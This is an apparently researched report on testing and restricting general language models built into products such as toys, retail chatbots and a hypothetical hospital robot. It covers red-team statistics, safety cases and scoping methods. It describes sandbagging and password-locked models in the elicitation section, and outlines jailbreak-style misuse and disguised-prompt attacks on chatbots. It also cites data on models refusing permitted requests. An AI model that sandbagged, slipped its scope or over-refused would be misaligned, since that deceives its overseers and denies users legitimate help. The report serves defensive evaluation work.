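OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced an audit of its model, content filters and data protection. The company's statement appears in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. That title is misleading because adult researchers, not children, had the conversations in PIRG's report.

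The bear was back on sale a week later, as Santa Clara University notes. Futurism found that FoloToy's website now let customers choose two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. This suggested that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, although KnowTechie pointed out that neither company had confirmed it.

PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025. The bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It also passed a third round of tests in November 2026, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

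A toymaker can apparently keep a general model away from these subjects, at least in the conversations PIRG tried. It is harder to tell whether the filters or the newer models made the difference, because FoloToy reviewed its filters at about the time the newer models became available, and the two changes were not tested separately in the retests.

#### Other toys in 2026

PIRG's November 2026 report covered seven toys, and two of them had much the same problems as the original Kumma. The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a detailed review. Both toys' safeguards again became less reliable as conversations went on.

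Two failures in seven tests are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Even if PIRG had picked the toys at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent, and campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews children's media, tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and found 27 percent of their answers inappropriate for children. Its testers chose the questions, so the figure does not show how often a child would hear such an answer in ordinary play.

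In March 2026, Futurism reported on a PIRG test of how five model suppliers sign up developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. After signing up, PIRG built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each. Integrators therefore should not assume that a supplier who lets them use a model has judged it suitable for their product.

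### Chatbots in shops and customer service

Retail cases have mostly lost companies money or embarrassed them. In March 2026, according to Gizmodo, developers noticed that the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer complex coding questions and write Python programs. One developer then reverse-engineered the chatbot's protocol, and people began to discuss such bots as a source of free computing. Gizmodo's report relies on what outsiders found, so it is weaker evidence than a test with a published method.

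Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case from early 2025. The Chinese social network Rednote had quickly added a translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users found that they could make it do other tasks. A company whose product is used this way pays for every answer, and heavy misuse can also slow the service for its real customers.

*Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, by McLaughlin and Holmes, reports that the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* says this happened fairly soon after the launch. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". Blaming the user is a weak defence for a product open to the public, since some people will always try such questions.

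In January 2024, a customer of the British delivery firm DPD could not get help with a missing parcel, so he asked the firm's chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. It did both, and DPD disabled it soon after the exchange spread on social media. The University of Sydney (2026) recounts this alongside a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had described a policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers. Air Canada's chatbot had made a mistake in a job it was supposed to do, but the same argument would be unlikely to succeed for an integrator that had forgotten to restrict an ability.

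The poem by DPD's chatbot reached the press because it was funny and the customer shared it. Chatbots don't make the news for declining to discuss Nazi Germany or for giving one patient bad advice about tablets. Press reports therefore overstate some problems and miss others, so counting them cannot give a failure rate. An integrator can get a better estimate by sampling its product's conversations, if its privacy rules allow, because these also include the requests the product refused and the mistakes nobody complained about.

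## What tests and supplier records can establish

An integrator has no customer conversations to sample before its product goes on sale, so it has to learn what a general model can do from the supplier's documents, published test results and its own tests. It can combine these into a useful but always incomplete list of the model's abilities.

### Drawing up the list

The easiest place to start is the *system card*, in which a supplier describes a model's performance and known risks. Cards tend to concentrate on the dangers that worry large developers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes what two of those developers planned to look for. Google DeepMind's list covered models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, help people develop biological threats, automate cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's list was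 similar but included persuasion. Neither list covers whether a model will interpret a rash, which a hospital would also want to know.

Cards can also leave out the figures a reader needs to judge a result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Even a card with exact numbers can be hard to interpret. In its card for Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the risk to a user depends on how many of those were harmful, which the card did not include.

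Integrators in the European Union can ask for more than the public model card. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. At a minimum, Annex XII requires this information to include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. Suppliers may protect trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt. Suppliers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The annex does not require a list of the model's other capabilities, but an integrator asking about a particular ability could cite the words "capabilities and limitations" in Article 53.

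An integrator that alters a model may take on a supplier's duties. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose deciding this by how much computing power the change took and whether it created or increased a risk. They also recommend that the supplier test the base model under general conditions and that the integrator test its adapted version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, the two companies can rerun a harmful request on it to see whether the fault existed before the integrator's changes.

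Public benchmarks cover more ordinary abilities than system cards do. A model that scores well on medical exam questions can probably discuss medicines, even if its card never mentions them. Safety benchmarks need more careful reading because their names can mislead. Kaur points out that XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that measure how often a model refuses when it should not. Benchmark prompts may also differ from what real users ask. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other but 0.057 for similarity to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

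The integrator can then test the model without the product's instructions, filters and tools, although a closed model will usually still have the supplier's safeguards. The integrator might start with the 20 app categories that Zhang and colleagues used and add subjects that come up in a hospital. These tests can reveal abilities that the supplier never mentioned, but only those that someone thinks to test for.

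Tests of the finished product come closest to what users will experience, but they do not explain the results. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, the model writes a crisis response, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Testing the model alone would not predict this outcome, and testing the whole chatbot would not show which part to fix.

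A safeguard can hide an unused ability during testing. For example, a hospital robot may refuse a question about doses only because a filter caught the word "tablet", but may answer a patient who says "pill". The integrator can look for such cases by repeating its tests with each safeguard switched off in turn.

Part of the robot's list might look like this, with invented results:

| Ability | Supplier's records | Bare model | Finished robot |
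|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on doses | High score on a medical benchmark | Answered 48 of 50 questions | Refused all 50 |
| Write software | Listed as an intended task | Completed 50 of 50 tasks | Refused 46, completed 4 |
| Edit a patient's record | Listed in the connector's manual | Called the edit function when asked | Connector rejected the call |
| Identify a medicine from a photo | Not mentioned | Failed all 50 tests | Not tested |

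The integrator should mark the ability to identify the medicine "not found" and record how it tested, because the model might succeed with a better prompt.

### Bringing out what a model can do

*Capability elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers may reword the request, supply worked examples, ask the model to reason in steps or give it a tool such as a calculator. They may also train it further on examples of the task, which is called *fine-tuning*. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, although extensive fine-tuning may have taught it something new. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the method may have been too weak, or the model may be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its true ability.

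To compare methods of bringing out unused abilities, researchers train models to hide a known ability. For example, a *password-locked* model does badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. A method that cannot bring out the ability without the password has missed something the model can do.

Whether a test reveals a hidden ability can depend on the method. Hofstätter and colleagues reported in 2025 that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a different form of steering that worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models. A tester who relied on the earlier form could have wrongly concluded that a model lacked an ability.

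A method with a good record may have succeeded only on easy cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that elicitation by further training worked, but warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. The exercise involved ten test models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) says that success on an easily unlocked test model does not show that the method is strong, and therefore uses models trained to resist both prompting and further training.

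Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means trying the test procedure on a model known to have the ability. An integrator can often use the bare model for this. In the table, the bare model answered 48 of the 50 questions about doses, and the robot answered none of the same questions. The questions clearly work, so the robot's safeguards probably explain the difference. The bare model identified none of the medicines in the 50 photos, and the integrator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was poor. Trying the photos on a second model known to identify medicines would help.

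Integrators do not need to bring out every ability in testing. A visitor using a hospital robot can reword a question repeatedly but cannot retrain the robot's model. Abilities that appear only after further training are therefore less urgent to test for, at least until the integrator or supplier trains the model again.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose the integrator asks the robot 3,000 questions outside its scope, and it handles every one correctly. Let *p* be the chance of a failure on a question of this kind. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

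(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. At that rate, a product would fail about 100 times in 100,000 requests.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 100,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
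| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rows for 520 and 2,100 match the sizes of two public benchmarks that Kaur examined. Kaur uses such figures both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests in a row, so a few hundred tests are enough to catch a common problem. Catching a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes nearly 30,000 tests.

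One failure in *n* tests still puts an upper bound of about 4.7/*n* on the failure rate, or 0.16 percent for 3,000 tests. But if the integrator rewrites the robot's instructions to fix that failure, it cannot simply count the other 2,999 results as clean tests of the new version.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few hundred questions and paraphrase each one several times, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the robot's 3,000 questions were ten versions of each of 300 originals, and *ρ* were 0.1, they would count as about 1,580 independent tests, and the bound would rise to roughly 0.19 percent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation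 and recommends a fuller statistical model when the grouping matters.

The bound on the failure rate also depends on how reliably failures are recognised. If an automated judge misses half of the robot's bad answers, the bound from 3,000 tests with no reported failures rises from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent.

#### Only for questions like those tested

The bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which describes a system that turns plain text into engineering models, applies the bound correctly. The system succeeded in all 604 cases, and the paper limits its claim of a failure rate below about 0.5 percent to cases drawn from the mixture it tested.

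A low overall failure rate can also mask a high rate on one subject. Suppose the integrator draws its 3,000 questions at random from everything people ask the robot, and one in 100 is about medicines. About 30 tests will be about medicines. Even if the robot passes all 30, its failure rate on those questions could still be almost 10 percent. The integrator should therefore test high-risk subjects separately, with enough questions on each to support the claim it wants to make.

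Attackers look for the rare input that works, as they did with Log4Shell, rather than choosing inputs at random. If a single sentence in ten million defeats the robot's limits, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the sentence will succeed every time. Kaur explains that finding no failures in one set of inputs puts no upper limit on failures in a different set unless something links the two. Most of the apps that Zhang and colleagues tested refused plainly worded malicious requests but carried out at least one malicious task when the requests were reworded.

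An integrator can hire experts to attack the product, but an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial. For a second trial, another expert has to start from the beginning without seeing the first one's notes.

A skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to provide the same evidence, if the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. These rates are hypothetical, and to find the real ones, the integrator would have to try the attack on models whose safety it already knew.

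### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

When the permitted failure rate is very low, tests before release have the same limit as service history. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours before it fails, so observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

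Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen quickly over its first few fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

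Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also stressed that software's reliability depends on how people use it, so an operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another.

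Computers have since made testing much cheaper. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes up to a million evaluations of language models on problems generated from school mathematics templates. When a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate was about five in a million, which works out to a 99 percent confidence level. This bound applies only to a narrow type of question with answers that a computer can check.

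Most of the robot's conversations are harder to judge. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster simulation had shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is right. The robot's maker might run 30,000 conversations in one night, but a nurse spending one minute on each would need 500 hours to check them. The maker could use another model as the judge, but would then need evidence about that model's mistakes.

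Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing could prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Testing can support a claim that a robot gives out-of-scope advice in fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. The robot should not need the much stronger claim that engineers make for an airliner's most critical functions, which testing cannot support.

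### Testing according to risk

Since nobody can test everything, the integrator has to decide where to put its effort. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks into six groups and suggests tests for each. For the hospital robot, they might look like this:

| Risk | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Says a medicine has arrived when it has not | Questions with known answers |
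| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Tells a patient to double a dose | Requests it must refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Reveals another patient's ward | Attempts to extract invented patient details |
| Bias | Gives less help to some groups of patients | Pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's background |
| Instability | Refuses less reliably after an update | The same tests on the old and new versions |
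| Deliberate misuse | Follows an instruction hidden in a delivery note | Attacks by people or other models |

Zhou divides the product into three layers: the filters and rules, the software that assembles the model's instructions and background information, and the application around them. Testers should check each risk mainly in the layer most responsible for controlling it, but they should also test the whole product. A filter that blocks a question about doses when a tester sends it directly may miss the same question inside a delivery note.

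Before testing, the integrator writes down, for each out-of-scope request, whether the product should refuse, redirect the user or give a permitted alternative. A program can check many responses, but experts have to review less obvious cases, such as a refusal that still mentions a drug's usual dose.

The amount of testing depends on the possible harm. Zhou suggests extensive tests for anything that affects clinical work or sensitive data, and lighter ones for a feature that only rephrases documentation. When an attack succeeds, the testers add it to the standard set of tests so that they can check for it again.

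Zhou bases the framework on published research and on experience with an assistant in a clinical research product. Nobody has yet compared results across organisations, so there is no evidence that the framework reduces harm. It sets no pass marks, but an integrator can use the 3/*n* rule to choose one. If patients ask the robot 2,000 questions about doses each year, and the hospital will accept at most two wrong responses, the failure rate must be no higher than 0.1 percent. To show that the robot meets this limit, the integrator needs to test it on 3,000 dose questions and find no wrong responses.

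#### Testing again after an update

A supplier's update reduces the value of old tests, because they measured a different model. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about bug fixes. A repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the original by any amount. A new version of a language model may change far more than a bug fix does.

Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important tests and running it whenever the supplier, model version, instructions or main documents change. Testers look for new errors, weaker refusals and leaks, but the answers need not match earlier ones word for word. A change of supplier or a wider purpose might require every test and a new round of attacks, while a small wording change in the instructions might require only some of the tests.

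A short rerun supports a weaker claim than the original tests did. If the robot passed 3,000 tests before an update and the integrator repeats only 300 of them afterwards, passing them all puts an upper bound of 1 percent on the new version's failure rate, rather than 0.1 percent. The old results may still be relevant if the two versions are very similar, but the integrator needs a reason to believe that they are. With a closed model, the integrator may have only the supplier's release notes.

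If the integrator repeats the same questions and keeps adjusting the robot's instructions until the robot passes, the questions are no longer a fair sample of what users ask. The integrator should set some questions aside and use them only to check a version that it has finished adjusting.

### The dispute over safety cases

Test results do not establish whether a product is safe enough to use. In many industries, engineers write a *safety case* to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific place, with evidence for each step of the argument. Safety researchers disagree about how well this method can work for products built on general models.

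McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that engineers can assess the safety of a general-purpose component if they examine the whole product where people will use it. They compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers would limit its force. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Even an electric car's motor is hard to assess on its own, because a designer might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle.

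*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the supplier's evidence could fit into a safety case. Results from testing and attacking the general model would support one part of the case. Other parts would cover the product's hazards, its safeguards, the people who use it and ethical questions such as privacy. For the hospital robot, the supplier might show how often the model follows hidden instructions, and the integrator would then show what such an instruction could make this robot do. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) applies the approach to closed models in safety-critical products, including assistants that talk to patients.

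In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins and colleagues at York criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely on developers failing to find problems when a model is ready to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it did not crash during a test.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering. The paper is mainly about military uses, but the objection applies more broadly. In established fields, a safety claim refers to a particular use and an agreed level of risk. AI companies apply terms such as "safety case" to general models that have neither, which can lead buyers to think a model meets standards it has never met. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and contrast it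 with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type and have no test for vehicles in general.

The paper gives *safety integrity levels* as an example of a real threshold. A safety function may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed at level 1, and up to 0.01 percent at level 4. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 tests without a failure would support the level 1 limit and 30,000 would support the level 4 limit, if the tests matched real conditions. A company that reports only that experts attacked its model and found few problems has not shown that the model meets either limit.

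York's researchers could reply that a narrow product, unlike a general model, has a specific use. The hospital can list what might go wrong on its wards and decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West allow for this, since they say assessments must address either specific uses or a range of agreed risk levels. Their objection is strongest against a supplier that declares a model safe for everyone, and much weaker against an integrator that makes a limited claim about one robot.

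But Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that an integrator who describes the hospital carefully still doesn't understand the model any better. York's standard adds to the difficulty, because it calls for evidence from the whole of development, most of which the buyer of a closed model can't see. Habli and colleagues also admit that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Some become paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

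In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), safety engineers from outside both groups, suggest a way to rely less on the model. They note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. The supplier of a general model doesn't know where people will use it, so the integrator has to identify the hazards. If the integrator has only weak evidence about one component, it should add another that compensates, such as a simple guard it can test thoroughly. They describe adjusting the model to correct its own weaknesses as "the fox guarding the henhouse".

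A brochure for the hospital robot might claim that it cannot change patient records and that it never advises on doses. An ordinary safety case can include the first claim, because a read-only account prevents such changes whatever the model can do. The second claim depends on the model, so the integrator should replace "never" with the measured bound on how often the robot gives such advice, and state which questions and which version of the model that bound covers.

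## Experiments on keeping a general model to one task

How often the hospital robot advises on doses depends partly on how its integrator restricts the model. Researchers use the term *scoping* for making a general model answer requests within a product's intended use and decline the rest. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that suppliers' safety training usually involves a small set of requests to refuse and a much larger set to accept, while scoping involves the opposite. An integrator can describe in a few lines what a delivery robot should answer, but could never list everything it should decline.

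### Where each method acts

| Method | What it would do in the robot | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tell the model to answer only questions about deliveries | The text the model reads |
| Separate classifier | Label each message, or each draft answer, as in or out of scope | Before or after the model |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Train the model on delivery questions with answers and other questions with refusals | The weights |
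| Preference training | Train the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other | The weights |
| Probe | Read the model's internal activity and decide whether to let it answer | Inside the model, before it writes |
| Circuit breakers | Train the model so that out-of-scope requests disrupt its internal activity | The weights |
| Fixed menu | Let the model choose only from replies the integrator wrote | The product's output |

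An integrator that rents a closed model can use a system prompt, a separate classifier or a fixed menu. The other methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, although some suppliers offer fine-tuning as a service. Classifiers and menus are wrappers, so the integrator can test them separately from the model.

A classifier on inputs can stop a request before the model processes it, but it has to work without the answer. A classifier on outputs can check the answer itself, but the product has to hold the answer back until the check is complete.

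The most common form of preference training is *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the model on two answers to each request and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. The better answer is the helpful one for a question about delivery and the refusal for a question about doses.

The strictest limit is to make the model choose from a fixed list of sentences. The robot might have only 40, such as "Your delivery is on its way" and "I'll call a nurse". The model still has to interpret the question, and it may choose the wrong sentence. It also can't answer a reasonable question that nobody planned for, such as whether the box should go in the fridge. But an engineer can confirm what the robot can say by reading the list.

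### Six methods on small models

Yunis and colleagues at IBM Research compared a system prompt, fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, a probe, circuit breakers, and fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers. They took requests from public collections and sorted them into ten kinds, such as judging whether a review is positive, summarising news, continuing a story and solving school mathematics problems.

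For each experiment, they put some kinds of request in an accept set and others in a reject set, normally with 2,048 training examples in each. They then measured how often the model refused requests from the accept set, the reject set and the kinds in neither set. They also scored its work on the accepted tasks, using accuracy for some and overlap with a reference answer for others.

The system prompt listed the permitted tasks and instructed the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." Fine-tuning treated that sentence as the correct answer to every request in the reject set. The other methods also used the system prompt, so the comparison mostly shows what each one added to it.

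#### How circuit breakers work

Another group designed circuit breakers in 2024 to block dangerous answers, and Yunis and colleagues adapted them. As a model reads a request, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Let *r*(*q*) be the arrow for request *q* before training and *r*′(*q*) the arrow afterwards. Training tries to make two penalties, or *loss terms*, as small as possible:

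- for requests in the accept set, ‖*r*(*q*) − *r*′(*q*)‖²
- for requests in the reject set, max(0, cos(*r*(*q*), *r*′(*q*)))

The accept penalty is the squared distance between the old arrow and the new one. It keeps the model's activity on proper requests close to what it was. The reject penalty depends on the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new arrow away from the old one until they are at right angles. Turning it further doesn't reduce the penalty, which can't fall below zero. Later layers then receive a signal they can't use to produce a sensible answer.

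A model with circuit breakers often responds with gibberish. In the longer version of the paper, which Yunis and colleagues first posted in 2024, one such model answers a request for a letter to a younger self by repeating "words" and "TV". A product would have to detect such output and show the user a proper refusal instead. The researchers counted this kind of repetition as a refusal, along with any answer with a word such as "cannot" or "sorry" near the start.

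#### What each method refused

One experiment used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The accept set had six kinds of language task, and the reject set had two, school mathematics and working out the results of described functions. Question answering and general requests, such as those for recipes, were in neither set, so they were new kinds of task.

| Method | Proper requests refused | Out-of-scope requests refused: kinds used in training | Out-of-scope requests refused: new kinds | Score on accepted tasks (0 to 1) |
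|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | Not scored |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on accepted tasks, because it also trained the model to do them. But the fine-tuned model refused new kinds of request less often than the model with only a prompt. It had learned to refuse requests involving mathematics or described functions, and this carried over poorly to requests for recipes. An integrator that tested it only on the kinds of request used in training would have seen a refusal rate of 95 percent and might have shipped it.

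Circuit breakers refused all off-task requests of the kinds used in training. They also refused an average of 79 percent of off-task requests of new kinds, far more than the prompt alone did, but the standard deviation was 23 points, so the rate on any particular subject could differ considerably. The score on accepted tasks did not change, and the share of proper requests refused stayed at 10 percent. Adding circuit breakers after fine-tuning kept fine-tuning's better score on accepted tasks and raised refusals of new kinds of off-task requests from 28 to 54 percent.

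The researchers also reversed the experiment, training the model to accept the two mathematical kinds of task and refuse the six language kinds. The refusal rate for new kinds of task rose to 52 percent with fine-tuning and 96 percent with circuit breakers. This time, combining the two methods did worse on proper requests than either alone, refusing 26 percent of them.

#### Variety in the training data

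The reversed experiment had more kinds of request to refuse, which may explain part of the improvement. Yunis and colleagues tested this by keeping the reject set at 2,048 examples while drawing them from more kinds of request. Circuit breakers worked better when there was little variety, but fine-tuning became much stronger as variety increased. Most methods also worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. An integrator preparing training data for the robot should therefore include many subjects to refuse, such as tax, poetry, doses and football, before collecting more examples of any one.

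Training examples that fall just outside the permitted task also matter. The researchers found that they could restrict a model to summarising news and have it refuse other summaries. Nearly every method except prompting taught the model this boundary when the training data included those other summaries. For the robot, the training data would include questions about medicines as well as requests for poems.

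Circuit breakers were hard to tune. Small differences in training length could change the results sharply, and the best layers to alter varied between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied data are hard to get.

#### People who try to get round the limits

The longer version of the paper also tests the methods against users who deliberately try to defeat the restriction but can change only their own messages. These tests used several published attack techniques, including an automated search by another model. Prompting and fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe often rejected legitimate requests too. None of the methods was "even close to perfect".

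Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity mainly near the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed it throughout. The researchers suggest this explains the difference, because circuit breakers left fewer gaps to exploit.

In an experiment they describe as quite small, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two smaller models, with science and technology questions as the permitted subject. The results were consistent with the earlier ones. Prompts again had little effect, and fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other subjects only modestly. Probes distinguished permitted questions from others more than 90 percent of the time.

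### Newer models follow a prompt better

The models in the IBM study date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose agents, including one that books medical appointments, and ran the agents on 20 open models and six closed ones.

Each agent received 50 questions within its task and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers then had another model disguise the exam questions as requests within the agent's task. For example, a fraction problem became part of a compliance audit. The table shows some of the English-language results.

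| Model | Proper questions answered | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

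Two of the closed models kept to their task at least 94 percent of the time on every measure with only a prompt. This weakens the IBM study's conclusion that prompting is inadequate, at least for an integrator that can afford a leading model. The prompts were also better. They listed what each agent should and should not do, gave sample refusals, and included rules for resisting manipulation, while the IBM prompt only named the tasks. We therefore can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from the models.

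Cheaper models from the same suppliers often did much worse, so an integrator that switches to a smaller model to save money has to test again whether its product stays in scope. Reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen-3 models that reasoned step by step before answering refused about 50 percent of plain out-of-scope questions on average, compared with 74 percent for versions that answered directly.

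Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each user message. One version, an instruction to return to the system prompt, raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent while barely reducing the share of proper questions it answered. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37 to 94 percent, but the share of proper questions it answered fell from 97 to 57 percent. Another version, an instruction to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, raised GPT-5's refusals from 63 to 75 percent and lowered the share of proper questions it answered by less than one percentage point.

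Exam questions are an easy test in one respect, because a question about world religions is obviously not about booking an appointment. The harder cases for a hospital robot are questions just outside its job, such as whether a patient may take the delivered tablets with milk. The researchers also found another disguise that worked on leading closed models, and they say a high score is necessary but not sufficient. The newest of these models are from 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

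Adding a limit to a prompt may help more than rewording one that is already there. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of agents under pressure to reach a goal, states the same limits both in a short casual message and in a formal document that lists what is in and out of scope. Across the models, the wording made no significant difference to how often agents broke the limits. Zhang and colleagues' marketplace apps improved because their new prompts included limits that the old ones lacked.

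### Can a prompt prevent medical advice?

In the United States, software that gives clinicians a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency, can count as a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a prompt could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 from producing output of this kind.

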